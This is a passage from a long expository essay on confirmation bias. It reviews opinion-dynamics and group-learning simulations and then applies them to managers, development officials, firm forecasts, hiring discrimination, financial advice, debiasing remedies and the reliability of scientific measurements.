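α·(1 + Σ μ·|source's position − innate opinion|)

Here α is the person's susceptibility to social influence, and μ measures how sharply a source's weight responds to changes in opinion. The sum is over all the sources. If α = 0.8 and there is one source, with μ = 0.25 and an opinion 0.5 away from the person's innate opinion, the quantity is 0.9. If it is 0.9 or less for everyone, any difference between two sets of starting opinions shrinks by at least 10% per round, so at most about 0.5% of it is left after 50 rounds.

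Even when only one outcome is possible, people settle on different opinions because their innate opinions differ. The first opinions people express have no permanent effect here, largely because a fixed innate opinion keeps pulling each person back. The condition that ensures a single outcome also limits the strength of the bias. When it fails, several outcomes may be possible again.

As an illustration, Abedinzadeh and Akyol used a friendship network of 41 young women from a study of teenagers' lifestyles. They asked what a health campaign should say about sport, alcohol, smoking and cannabis to reduce cannabis use most. Without confirmation bias, the best message was to avoid all three drugs, which cut average use by 40%. With confirmation bias, the best message tolerated alcohol once or twice a year and cut average use by 24%. A campaign that condemns all three drugs is further from the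 opinions of the people it targets, so they give it less weight. The percentages mean little, because Abedinzadeh and Akyol set the model's parameters by rules of thumb, as they make clear.

### Who talks to whom, and what the data show

The models differ in whom people hear as much as in how they listen.

| Model | Whom people hear | Use of data |
|---|---|---|
| Allahverdyan and Galstyan | One speaker at a time, who never changes | General comparison with earlier experiments |
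| Nishi and Masuda | Anyone in the group, with equal probability | None |
| Sikder and colleagues | The same k neighbours every round | County survey with stand-ins for k and f |
| Chen and colleagues | All their neighbours every round | Starting opinions from Twitter |
| Abedinzadeh and Akyol | Fixed friends and outside sources | One real friendship network |

These assumptions can matter as much as the bias. In Nishi and Masuda's group, a 10% minority needs a q of 0.44 to survive because 90% of its conversations are with the majority. If its members had 40% of their conversations with one another, a q of 0.16 would be enough, and if they had half, any bias would be enough. A researcher who saw the minority survive would need to know who had talked to whom to tell a strong bias from a habit of talking to like-minded people.

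People also choose whom they associate with. In *Bias, Belief and Consensus* (Ngampruetikorn and Stephens, 2015), people can replace their links to others, and confirmation bias then separates them by opinion. In *Polarizing Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2022), one person's influence on another can change and links can disappear, but new links never form.

Researchers have fitted very little of this to data. Chen and colleagues estimated Twitter users' opinions on six events from the wording of their posts, then calculated the β, or degree of entrenchment, at which each network would split. The thresholds were 7.5 for the 2015 British election, 4.9 for the 2016 American one and 2.9 for the television series *Game of Thrones*. For two football events, they were 3.3 and 11.7, but which is which differs between the article's text and its table. Chen and colleagues did not estimate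 how entrenched the users were, or check whether the users' opinions later divided as the model predicts.

*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field of that name and sorts its models by the mechanism that changes individual opinions and by the pattern that results, such as consensus, fragmentation or polarization. Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Polarization, for instance, can come from biased weighting of other people's opinions, from moving away from opponents, or from algorithms that choose what people see. Reproducing a divided population with a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model's mechanism caused the division.

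Starnini and colleagues say the effort to connect models more closely to data is still under way. Large datasets from social media have helped, but they often record opinions indirectly or with bias. *The drivers of online polarization* (2022) is one attempt to fit models to such data. None of the five models in the table takes the strength of its bias from experiments like those in the previous section, where researchers knew what evidence each person had seen.

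## When bias helps a group and when it harms it

In the groups described in the previous section, people mostly shared opinions and old signals, and bias made false beliefs persist. Bias can have a different effect in groups that can also run new tests. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because nobody learns how good a theory is unless someone defends it for a while. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) simulated this idea in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* and explain the simulation step by step in a later chapter, *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*.

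Each agent, or simulated person, chooses between two options. Option A pays off with probability 0.499 and option B with probability 0.5, but the agents don't know this. Each agent counts successes and failures for each option and estimates the option's chance of paying off as the share of successes. The counts start at random values between 0 and 4, so the agents begin with different, weakly held opinions. In every round, each agent tries only the option it currently rates higher, 1,000 times, then adds the results to its counts and reports them to its neighbours.

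Gabriel and O'Connor deliberately made the problem hard. The number of successes in 1,000 tries typically varies by about 16 through chance alone, while the better option, B, averages only one more success than A. If one agent tries A 1,000 times and another tries B 1,000 times, A gets more successes about 47% of the time. Identifying the better option with 95% reliability would take about 1.35 million tries of each.

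### Rejecting other people's results

Before using a neighbour's results, a biased agent works out how likely those exact results were, given its own counts. It then accepts them with probability

(likelihood of the results)ᵗ

where t is the strength of the bias. With t = 0, the agent accepts everything. If the likelihood is 0.1, the agent accepts the results 56% of the time for t = 0.25, 32% for t = 0.5 and 18% for t = 0.75. (The chapter prints the last figure as .17.) Agents always accept their own results.

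In practice, agents accept reports much less often, because any exact number of successes out of 1,000 is unlikely. An agent with no opinion gives each of the 1,001 possible results a probability of about 0.001, so it accepts 18% of reports for t = 0.25, 3% for t = 0.5 and 0.6% for t = 0.75. The table shows how the acceptance rate depends on experience when t is 0.25.

| What the agent has seen of an option | Accepts 500 successes in 1,000 | Accepts 650 successes in 1,000 |
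|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 20% | 19% |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 30% | 10% |

The more experienced agent is less likely to accept surprising results, which fits evidence that people show more confirmation bias when they are more confident. But the rule treats surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results the same way. An agent that has seen thousands of tries of B, half of them successful, accepts a report of 532 successes 24% of the time, and a report of 468 equally often, even though B is its favourite option. This is closer to a mixture of conservatism and discounting by distance than to confirmation bias in the strict sense.

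Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule that does depend on direction. If an agent believes with probability p that an option is the better one, it accepts results supporting that option with probability p^t. With t = 0.5, an agent that is 80% sure of B accepts results favouring B 89% of the time and results favouring A 45% of the time. Both rules led to the same conclusions.

### More often right, but later

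Under either rule, every group eventually agrees on one option, and stronger bias makes groups more likely to settle on B. Gabriel and O'Connor found this in networks of several shapes and sizes, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. The table shows the share of groups that settled on B with t = 0.25, when any two agents had a 50% chance of being neighbours. In the second row, agents could also reject their own results.

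| Number of agents | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept own results | 75.7% | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| May reject own results | 81.9% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

The benefit therefore doesn't depend on agents trusting their own tests. Groups did slightly better when agents doubted those too.

Groups go wrong when everyone stops testing B too soon. Suppose six unbiased agents share all their results, and in the first round three test A and three test B. All six then have the same 3,000 tries of each option, and their different starting counts hardly matter. They will nearly always agree on which option looks better, and in almost half of such groups it will be A. All six agents in those groups then test A, so their estimate of A moves toward its true value of 49.9%, but their estimate of B stays where it was. If B succeeded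 in 49% or less of its 3,000 tries, which happens about one time in seven, the group will almost certainly never test it again.

A group that overrates option A corrects its mistake, because it keeps testing A and discovers that A is worse than it thought. Only an underrated option can stay misjudged, because nobody collects the evidence that would correct the group's estimate.

With t = 0.5, an agent accepts only about 3% of its neighbours' reports in the first round, so at first each agent learns almost alone. An unlucky run for B then discourages only the one or two agents who saw it, while others keep testing B, and their results slowly reach everyone else. Gabriel and O'Connor compare this with the philosopher Kevin Zollman's earlier finding that groups choose better when their members have fewer neighbours or start with more stubborn opinions. In all three cases, early bad luck is less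 likely to mislead everyone at once.

Biased groups took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups in the chapter agreed within 10,000 rounds. With t = 0.25 or 0.5, Gabriel and O'Connor ran the simulations for 20,000 rounds to get more than 99% of groups to agree. With t = 0.75, some groups (under 5%) were still divided after 30,000 rounds.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the group will use the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of unbiased groups settle on A almost immediately and the rest on B. Biased groups spend 5,000 rounds with half their members on each option, and then only 10% settle on A. An agent who chooses A loses an average of one payoff per round compared with choosing B. Unbiased agents therefore lose an average of 0.3 payoffs per round, while biased agents lose 0.5 per round for 5,000 rounds and 0.1 after that. Their total losses are equal after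 10,000 rounds, so a group that will be choosing for fewer rounds than that would do better without the bias.

### When unlikely results never get through

In the simulations so far, an agent always has some chance of accepting a report. Even if that chance is only one in a thousand, the agent has about a 0.005% chance of rejecting 10,000 reports in a row. So as long as some agents keep testing B, the others will eventually accept some of their results.

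Gabriel and O'Connor then replaced the chance of acceptance with a cut-off. Agents discard every report whose likelihood falls below it and accept the rest. Groups can now stay split permanently, because some agents prefer A, find the reports about B too unlikely to believe, and never test B themselves. The groups in the previous section could also stay split, but they had nobody running tests. Here the split persists even though other agents keep producing evidence that would settle the question.

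As the cut-off becomes stricter, groups are less likely to agree on either the right option or the wrong one. With the strictest cut-offs, almost every group splits. A mild cut-off slightly raises the share of agents who end up preferring B, for the same reason as before, but stricter cut-offs lower it.

After a few thousand rounds, the two kinds of group would be hard to tell apart because both would be divided, even though only one of the divisions would be temporary. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a real disagreement is a useful period of exploration or a permanent split.

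Bias can also add to other causes of slow agreement. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman writes that limiting information and giving people extreme priors can each help a group, but that doing both makes differences of opinion last too long. A bias that helps a closely connected group might therefore harm one whose members rarely communicate.

### Learners who exaggerate the difference

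In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of learner. Their agents, like the biased learners in the bandit tasks, have a higher learning rate for payoffs that confirm their latest choice. But each agent also sees what every other agent chose and received. Each payoff is +1 or −1, so an option that pays +1 with probability 0.9 is worth 0.8 on average.

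Agents in this model don't always choose the option they rate higher. The probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + exp(−4·gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two estimates. Suppose the options pay +1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, which Bergerot and colleagues call a rich environment. Their true values are 0.8 and 0.4, so an agent that knew both values would choose the better one only 83% of the time.

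Bias can raise the probability of choosing the better option by widening the gap between an agent's estimates of the two options. Suppose an agent's learning rates have a ratio of 3, it always chooses the better option, and it sees others try the worse one. Its estimates settle at about 0.93 for the better option and −0.13 for the worse one, and the probability of choosing the better option rises to 98.5%. In the simulations, where agents sometimes choose the worse option themselves, this probability for groups of five was 84% without bias, 95% with a ratio of 3, and 87% with a ratio of 9.

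A lone learner gets no payoffs from the option it rejects, so its bias inflates both estimates. The table shows where its estimates would settle, and how often it would then choose the better option, in the rich environment and in a poor one where the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1.

| Ratio of learning rates | Rich: estimates | Rich: chooses better option | Poor: estimates | Poor: chooses better option |
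|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.80 and 0.40 | 83% | −0.40 and −0.80 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.93 and 0.75 | 67% | 0.13 and −0.50 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.98 and 0.91 | 57% | 0.59 and 0 | 91% |

In the rich environment, both estimates approach the maximum of 1, so the gap between them closes. In the poor environment, the better option's estimate has room to rise above the other. Pairs have some of the same trouble as lone learners. In the rich environment, strongly biased pairs chose the better option 69% of the time, compared with 85% for unbiased pairs. Larger groups tolerate more bias because someone is more likely to be trying the other option. The best ratio was between 2 and 3 in both the rich environment and one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the poor environment, performance rose with the bias and then levelled off.

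In the two better environments, strongly biased pairs also tended to split, with one agent settling on each option. This was rare in groups of five.

In both models, moderate bias helps a group and strong bias can hurt it, but for different reasons. Gabriel and O'Connor's agents benefit because they keep collecting evidence about both options. Bergerot and colleagues' agents benefit because exaggerated estimates compensate for erratic choices, so an agent that had accurate estimates and always chose the option with the higher one would not need the bias. Bergerot and colleagues also note that a tendency to repeat choices might produce the same performance curves, and the difficulty of telling that tendency apart from confirmation bias is also what made the bias hard to measure in individuals.

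### Discussion without new evidence

Stubbornness helps less when a group can only argue. In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) simulated discussions of a yes-or-no question. Agents start with different degrees of belief in the right answer, averaging above 50%. At each step, a randomly chosen agent gives an argument for the side it favours, and the others update their beliefs.

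Biased listeners distort an argument's strength according to how sure they already are. For example, a listener might be 80% sure of their view and have a bias of medium strength (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Argument | Belief after correct updating | Belief after biased updating |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely if the view is true | 92% | 95% |
| Equally likely either way | 80% | 86% |
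| Three times as likely if the view is false | 57% | 67% |

Baccini and colleagues defend this rule as potentially rational. On their account, a listener who hears an argument checks whether the view fits their background beliefs, and a good fit is extra evidence. But in their formula the fit depends only on how strongly the listener already holds the view, so the rule counts that belief twice, and this double counting separates bias from reasonable doubt. Even an argument with no bearing on the question makes the listener surer, and more such arguments would make them surer still.

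Before discussion, a majority favoured the right answer in about 84% of groups. Discussion always lowered this figure when the agents were all equally biased or all unbiased. Without bias, it fell to 65% for groups of 11 and 52% for groups of 501. In small groups, bias made the drop smaller, and stronger bias made it smaller still. Baccini and colleagues point out that this happened for the wrong reason. Biased agents changed their minds less often, so fewer correct majorities had time to collapse. In large groups, bias made almost no difference to the majority.

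This result depends on how the agents argue. Agents who are wrong find arguments just as strong as those of agents who are right, so listeners learn from an argument only which side the speaker is on. Gabriel and O'Connor's agents report test results, which favour B in the long run whoever collects them. This difference also helps to explain why larger groups did better in their model, where more agents ran more tests, and worse in this one, where more agents meant a greater chance that someone on the wrong side would speak early and win over listeners with mild views.

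Groups of every size did better in discussion than unbiased groups when the agents who started out right were more biased than those who started out wrong, and worse when the wrong side was more biased. The first pattern might be realistic for mathematical problems, since people who have found the right solution are seldom talked out of it. On most questions, nobody can ensure that the people who are right are the more biased ones.

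### What the benefit depends on

The benefit that Gabriel and O'Connor found is limited to hard problems. If A succeeds with probability 0.475 instead of 0.499, a single test of each option favors B, the better one, about 87% of the time. Nearly every unbiased group then chooses B, and bias can do little except slow the group down.

A problem can also be hard because data are scarce, but bias then helps less than one might expect. With 10 tries per round instead of 1,000, groups do worse overall, and a bias of t = 0.5 improves their results by a smaller amount. Because only 11 results are possible, each is more likely, and an agent with no opinion accepts 30% of reports instead of 3%. The same value of t thus represents a much weaker bias. Rounding has a similar effect. If agents reported the results of 1,000 tries to the nearest whole percentage, an agent with no opinion would accept about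 10% of reports. A "moderate" bias in the model therefore has no fixed meaning outside it, and we can't use these simulations to determine how much bias a real committee should want.

The agents also share every result honestly, including those that make their favourite option look bad. People who report selectively would pass on less of the evidence that eventually brings the group together. Who talks to whom matters too. In the simulations of *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), even agents who updated correctly split into opposed camps, and did worst, when they exchanged a lot of information but mostly with like-minded partners. When everyone exchanged all the relevant information, they moved toward the truth whatever they had believed at first.

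Bergerot and colleagues expect bias to be a disadvantage if the better option changes over time, because biased agents are slow to switch from the option they favour, but they did not simulate this.

Even when bias helps the group, that gives no individual member a reason to be biased. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who wants the best expected outcome for their own decisions never does worse, on average, by using free evidence. An agent that rejects a neighbour's results makes worse choices in the meantime, while the rest of the group shares the benefit of its continued testing, so each member would prefer the others to be the biased ones. Gabriel and O'Connor accept that the biased agents ignore good evidence, and say that whether they should do so depends on their goals. They also note that agents who occasionally test an option they rate lower are less likely to get stuck on a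 bad one. That would keep the group gathering evidence on B without anyone misjudging the evidence.

Good's theorem assumes that people act on their estimates without error. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, found that a single learner that makes noisy choices can earn more with a confirmation bias than without one, over a wide range of settings. The bias tends to make the learner overvalue better options and undervalue worse ones. These estimates are wrong, but the wider gap between them makes noise less likely to change the choice.

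## What the models imply for managers and policymakers

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to launch a product that must sell an average of 103 units per shop each week to break even. Each trial result is one shop's sales in one week. The noise is 20 and the true mean is 100, so the firm should not launch. The manager wants to launch, and treats every result below their current estimate as having twice the variance of a result above it. This is the constant variance ratio with k = 2, applied to low results instead of high ones. Its lasting bias is 0.28 times the noise, so the manager's estimate settles near 105.5.

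The table compares this manager, once their estimate has reached 105.5, with an unbiased analyst whose estimate is 100. It leaves out both people's priors, which matter little after this many results. The last column accounts for chance variation in the trial and assumes that the manager launches whenever their estimate is above 103.

| Results | Analyst's probability of beating break-even | Manager's probability of beating break-even | Chance that the manager launches |
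|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% | 70% | 73% |
| 100 | 7% | 85% | 89% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 98% | 99% |

With 25 results, about a quarter of such managers would happen to see poor sales and avoid the mistake, but with 400, fewer than one in a hundred would. An owner who doubts the manager's judgement and asks for a larger trial therefore makes the wrong launch more likely and the manager more confident in it.

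If the break-even were 95, the manager and the analyst would both launch, and if it were 110, neither would, so the bias would not matter in either case. If the true means of a firm's candidate products followed a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 15, this manager would eventually misjudge about 15% of them.

The lasting bias shrinks with the noise, so a manager who saw only four-week averages, and discounted low ones in the same way, would settle on an estimate of 102.8, just on the right side of break-even.

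### Paying someone to find out

This manager favours one answer from the start. Rabin and Schrag consider an agent who starts with no preference but misreads evidence against their current belief. An owner hires the agent to invest one dollar in a safe asset or one of two risky ones. The safe asset returns one dollar. One risky asset will return R, between 1 and 2 dollars, and the other will return nothing. Both are initially equally likely to be the good one, so guessing between them would return R/2 on average, less than the safe dollar.

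Because signals about the risky assets are free, even a tiny share of the returns gives the agent a reason to gather signals until they feel certain and then put the whole dollar into one risky asset. An agent who read every signal correctly would always choose the right asset. With a signal accuracy of 0.75 and a misreading probability of 0.5, the agent becomes certain of the wrong asset with probability 7/52, the same as for a patient with those values.

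The owner then receives R with probability 45/52 and nothing otherwise. An owner who cares only about the average return should want the agent to gather evidence only if 45R/52 is more than 1, which means R must exceed about 1.16. Below that, the owner does better with an uninformed agent who leaves the dollar in the safe asset. If R is above 1.33, the owner should want an informed agent however severe the bias, because even an agent who learns only from the first signal is right 75% of the time.

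A cautious owner requires a higher R. If the owner values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, R must exceed about 1.34. Rabin and Schrag prove that whenever permanent error is possible, a sufficiently cautious owner prefers the uninformed agent.

A misreading probability of 0.5 is probably too high for most people. *How much do we learn?* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2025) estimated from choices in an experiment that people misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors. They also acted as if they missed 28% of all signals, which slows learning but does not make a false belief permanent. At a misreading probability of 0.19, an agent can be permanently wrong only if each signal is right less than about 62% of the time. If signals are right 75% of the time, this agent always finds the truth, and the owner should want them to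 gather evidence. If signals are right 60% of the time, the agent ends up certain of the wrong asset about 6.5% of the time, and the owner should want them to gather evidence only if R exceeds 1.07. Keeping an agent uninformed therefore makes sense mainly when each piece of evidence is weak and the possible gain is small.

The example also depends on the agent making the investment. If the agent only reported their beliefs, an owner who knew about the bias could allow for it. Rabin and Schrag could not find psychological research that settled whether people recognise this bias in others.

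### Officials reading research results

Vivalt and Coville studied people who act on evidence in their work. They surveyed attendees of week-long workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where government officials and researchers plan evaluations of development programmes. They report 162 participants out of 526 eligible attendees in the text, but 180 out of 552 in the tables. Interviews by video and at the two banks' headquarters brought the total to 400. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were split almost equally between researchers and practitioners, such as aid agency staff.

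Each participant considered a hypothetical programme, such as cash transfers, in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They used sliders to spread probability over its possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw results from two replications and moved the sliders again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the outlying result was two points above or below the participant's average estimate. They also varied whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

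They calculated the learning rate for each answer. Good news raised it by 0.17 in the analysis that kept rates between −0.5 and 1.5. In a stricter analysis that kept only rates between 0 and 1, the increase was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Only 55% of the rates were in that range, so the answers were noisy. The median participant responded as if the results were 0.23 points higher than they were.

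Participants also became too sure of their estimates. Vivalt and Coville attribute this to "variance neglect", or paying too little attention to how precise a result is. Their direct evidence for it is weak. Participants distinguished less than they should have between narrow and wide intervals, but this shortfall was significant in only one of three analyses. Their formula for the bias also fits the idea poorly. It subtracts the same amount, about 1 squared percentage point, from the variance of every result, so it implies that people overreact most to precise results. Someone who neglected precision would treat precise and imprecise results too much alike.

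One simulation estimated the combined effect of the two biases on a typical participant who reads six studies resembling the real research on cash transfers. This person would expect a gain of 4.5 points, almost 10% more than the 4.1 points that someone with the same prior would expect after updating correctly. The range that the person considers 95% likely to contain the effect would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow. In the simulations, the errors persisted even as the number of studies approached 50, far more than exist on most development programmes.

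Before seeing any results, policymakers expected the largest effects and were the most certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes than the researchers did. Researchers expected the smallest effects and were the least certain. The biases did not differ significantly between the groups, so they cannot explain why the groups started so far apart. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups may have seen different evidence in the past. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference between the groups, whose median shifts were 0.52 points for policymakers, 0.22 for practitioners and 0.18 for researchers.

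Some participants also divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence showed cash transfers working one point better, participants gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. A policymaker who reads results as 0.52 points higher than they are would therefore give cash transfers about 3.7 percentage points too much, roughly a tenth of their average share of 36%.

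This experiment measures wishful updating rather than confirmation bias in the strict sense, because good news did not fit a participant's beliefs any better than bad news did. Someone who expected a gain of 4 points saw an outlying result of either 6 or 2, equally far from what they believed. If the participants had confirmation bias in the strict sense, those who doubted the programme would have favoured the low results, and their shift would have been smaller or even negative. Vivalt and Coville found no relationship between a participant's shift and the effect they had expected.

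### Owners forecasting their own sales

In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) studied forecasts with real consequences. They asked 6,594 American firms, most of them small, to forecast their next three months of sales through a payments company. Nearly all the respondents were founders or chief executives. The researchers checked the forecasts against the payments company's records and paid a reward, usually $25, for each forecast within 10% of actual sales.

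Only 18% of the forecasts were that close, and on average they were 16% too high. The owners also estimated the probabilities of various outcomes, and their answers implied about half the true variance. Their past errors predicted their later ones. Among firms that answered at least eight of the ten surveys, lasting differences between firms explained more than 30% of the variation in errors.

The owners' error persisted for years despite regular sales figures, much like the lasting bias of the manager with the new product. But the owners were also overconfident, expecting sales to vary less than they did. The manager, who thinks low results are noisier than they are, would expect sales to vary more than they do. Discounting low results by a constant ratio therefore cannot fully explain the owners' beliefs. Bloom and colleagues also did not measure how owners weighed individual pieces of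 evidence. They suggest that some of the optimism may come from owners' desire to encourage themselves, their employees or their investors.

### Hiring after a bad experience

Some managers keep a mistaken belief because they stop collecting evidence about it. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) studied the hiring records of more than 27,000 managers at a large American retailer between 2009 and 2016. Staff turnover is high and costly in retail, so the study treated a new worwho left unusually soon as a bad experience for the manager and one who stayed unusually long as a good one. It compared each manager's later hiring with the hiring predicted from the store, department and local labour market.

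At one firm, managers who had bad experiences with Black workers hired fewer of them afterwards, and the effects of early bad experiences lasted especially long. Managers' first experiences alone reduced later Black hiring by an estimated 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year. Good and bad experiences were about as common with Black workers as with white ones, so the reduction came from how managers responded to those experiences.

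A manager may hire fewer people from a group after a bad experience without misreading any evidence, but then has fewer chances to find out that the experience was unrepresentative. Similarly, in Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, a group of learners that underrates the better option stops testing it and never learns its mistake. The response to bad experiences was strongest among inexperienced managers, which is consistent with correct updating, since someone who has seen little should learn more from each case. Managers responded to their own experiences but apparently not to those of other managers in the same store, which is harder to reconcile with good learning because those managers' hires were evidence too.

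Benson and Lepage also checked whether managers who were prejudiced from the start could have produced the pattern. Such managers should have taken longer than others to hire their first Black worker and had repeated bad experiences. Neither was true. Managers who had already had a bad experience were less likely to have another with their current Black hires, perhaps because they now hired only stronger candidates.

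Confirmation bias could produce lasting discrimination in a different way. *Discrimination with Inaccurate Beliefs and Confirmation Bias* (Ruzzier and Woo, 2023) models employers who see everything a worker produces but pull each observation toward their existing belief, as in Fryer and colleagues' model of normally distributed readings. The wage settles between the stereotype and the worker's true productivity. Suppose true productivity is 100, the stereotype is 80, and the employer's prior belief carries as much weight as four observations. The wage settles at about 84 however long the worker stays, and it would come closer to 100 only if each observation were clearer.

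The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager who has stopped hiring from a group needs more experience with it, while an employer who interprets every result through a stereotype gains little from more results and needs clearer ones. The retailer's records fit the first explanation, and Ruzzier and Woo say that systematic evidence of confirmation bias in firms is still scarce. Some distorted judgements of candidates also have causes other than confirmation bias. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated labour market and concludes that stereotyping explains its results better than confirmation bias and several other mechanisms.

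### First impressions of financial advisers

Like managers assessing new staff, clients must judge advisers on work they may not understand. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, showed 2,003 Australians videos of two financial advisers discussing four topics, such as credit card debt and the fees of index funds. On each topic, one adviser gave good advice and the other gave bad advice, and participants chose whose to follow. Each adviser was right twice, but the order varied. Participants chose the good advice 88% of the time on credit cards but only 64% of the time on index funds.

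Agnew and colleagues used the participants' choices to distinguish clients who ignore advice they cannot judge from clients who count such advice as good if they already think well of the adviser and as bad if they don't. The second kind treat unclear advice as people treat ambiguous signals in Fryer and colleagues' model. About 63% of the participants fitted the second description. A model that allowed for both kinds of client predicted the choices better than one in which everyone ignored unclear advice, including for 100 participants whose answers the researchers had set aside.

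In their illustration, a client receives one piece of clearly good advice from an adviser, then three pieces the client cannot judge. After the first piece, the client would pay $176 more for an hour with this adviser than with the other. After all four, a client who ignores unclear advice would still pay $176 more, while a biased client would pay $214 more, an increase of 22% (the paper gives 18%). These amounts are rough, because the researchers' estimates of how much extra clients would pay for a preferred adviser range from $189 to $4,639. The researchers also had to infer each person's beliefs from a handful of choices, and assumed that everyone was either wholly biased or not biased at all.

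A later version of the study, also by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, found that younger, more trusting, more impulsive, less financially literate and less numerate participants were the most likely to pay a poor adviser. An adviser could exploit this by starting with easy topics on which the client can recognise good advice. In BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, Bateman says an earlier experiment shows that such manipulation is possible, not that it happens.

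### Remedies that researchers have tested

One simple remedy is to show people a study's sample size. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers, who could bid up to 100 tokens for research results that would help them win a bonus. A correct updater with the same priors would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise results and 5 for the least precise. Workers who saw 95% confidence intervals bid 22 and 17. When they saw the equivalent sample sizes instead, they bid 26 and 15. Sample sizes made them respond more to precision, but still only about a third as much as they should have. The workers also bid more for 99% intervals than for 95% intervals that carried the same information, which suggests many people misunderstand confidence intervals.

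Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and districts prefer evidence from larger studies, so officials may respond to sample sizes as the workers did. Knowing the sample size might help someone judge how much to trust a study, but it would not stop them from trusting good news more than equally precise bad news.

Training has produced mixed results. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students took a single training session against confirmation bias, either before or after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those trained before the case were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed its initial hypothesis. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, found a benefit in an experiment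 with most of the national risk analysts in one European country. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* reports that teaching deputy ministers in Pakistan about causal evidence made them more responsive to it.

The training that Bloom and colleagues gave firms had no measurable effect. It taught forecasting through up to ten practice forecasts for an imaginary business and did not target confirmation bias. Asking owners to think through different scenarios before forecasting did not help either. Showing them a dashboard of their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about 2 percentage points. Offering $400 for accuracy cut average optimism by about three quarters, but each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 points, because most errors were particular to each firm. None of these gains lasted until the next survey, about six months later.

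Vivalt and Coville review earlier experiments that had some success with group deliberation, decision aids, and presenting the combined results of many studies instead of individual ones. Combining studies is close to what the launch example suggests, because a person who sees one average has fewer separate results to discount.

### Remedies that exist only in models

Rabin and Schrag propose, but did not test, limiting how much an agent can stake on one choice. The limit would let the owner use the agent's information without staking everything on the agent's judgment. For example, suppose an agent is certain of a choice but is right with probability 45/52, and a risky asset pays back 1.5 times the investment if the agent is right and nothing otherwise. An owner who values each doubling of wealth equally would want about 60% of the money in the asset, while the agent would put in all of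 it.

The models also suggest dividing the evidence among more people. A person at even odds reads their first signal correctly, so a majority vote of five people who each see one signal of accuracy 0.75 will be right 90% of the time. One person who sees unlimited signals of that accuracy, but misreads half of those that contradict their current belief, is right only 87% of the time. But a vote is not always better than weighing people's stated confidence. Suppose signals have an accuracy of 0.6, two people are 60% sure of one hypothesis, and a third is 77% sure of the other. If all three update correctly, the third person's evidence outweighs the other two's, and the decision-maker should be 60% sure that the third is right. If the bias is severe, the third person may have learned little after the first signal, and the majority may be the better guide. A decision-maker who doesn't know how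 biased the three are cannot tell which rule to use.

Ruzzier and Woo cite a 2010 model in which rotating staff between jobs reduces the bias, because a new supervisor judges the worker afresh. For hiring, Benson and Lepage suggest algorithms that draw on the experience of many managers, but their study did not test any.

A firm could also correct managers' forecasts using their past errors. Each owner's past errors predict that owner's later ones, but errors differ so much between firms that subtracting the average optimism of 16% from every forecast would help little. In the launch example, if the manager's earlier estimates had typically been 5 or 6 units above actual sales, the firm could subtract that amount from the next estimate. This works only if the firm also records the sales of products the manager wanted to drop. If it records only the products the manager wanted to launch, which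 tend to be those with the luckiest trials, even an unbiased manager's estimates will look too high. The firm could also fix the weight of each trial result before the manager sees any of them, much as scientists do in blind analysis.

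## What the models imply for scientists

Scientists are often right to doubt other people's results, because published margins of error tend to be too small. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) checked about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between them by their combined standard error. If the quoted errors were right, about 5% of these ratios would exceed 2, but 16% did in particle physics and 18% did in medical research. Ratios above 5 should occur less than once in a million pairs, but they made up 2% of the medical ones.

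Agreement was even worse in comparisons between laboratories, where 35% of gaps were above 2. The laboratories in these comparisons measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, so wanting a particular answer cannot explain the disagreement. Baker reports a similar problem in meta-analyses, which pool many studies of the same question. In more than half of them, the results scatter more widely than the quoted errors allow. In medicine this may happen because the studies treated different kinds of patients.

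Bailey also found that the gaps follow t-distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does. The person in Baker's sweet-spot model expects a reading to be far off occasionally, in either direction, and so has a more accurate picture of published science than a correct updater who trusts every quoted error.

### Doubting every study or only the unwelcome ones

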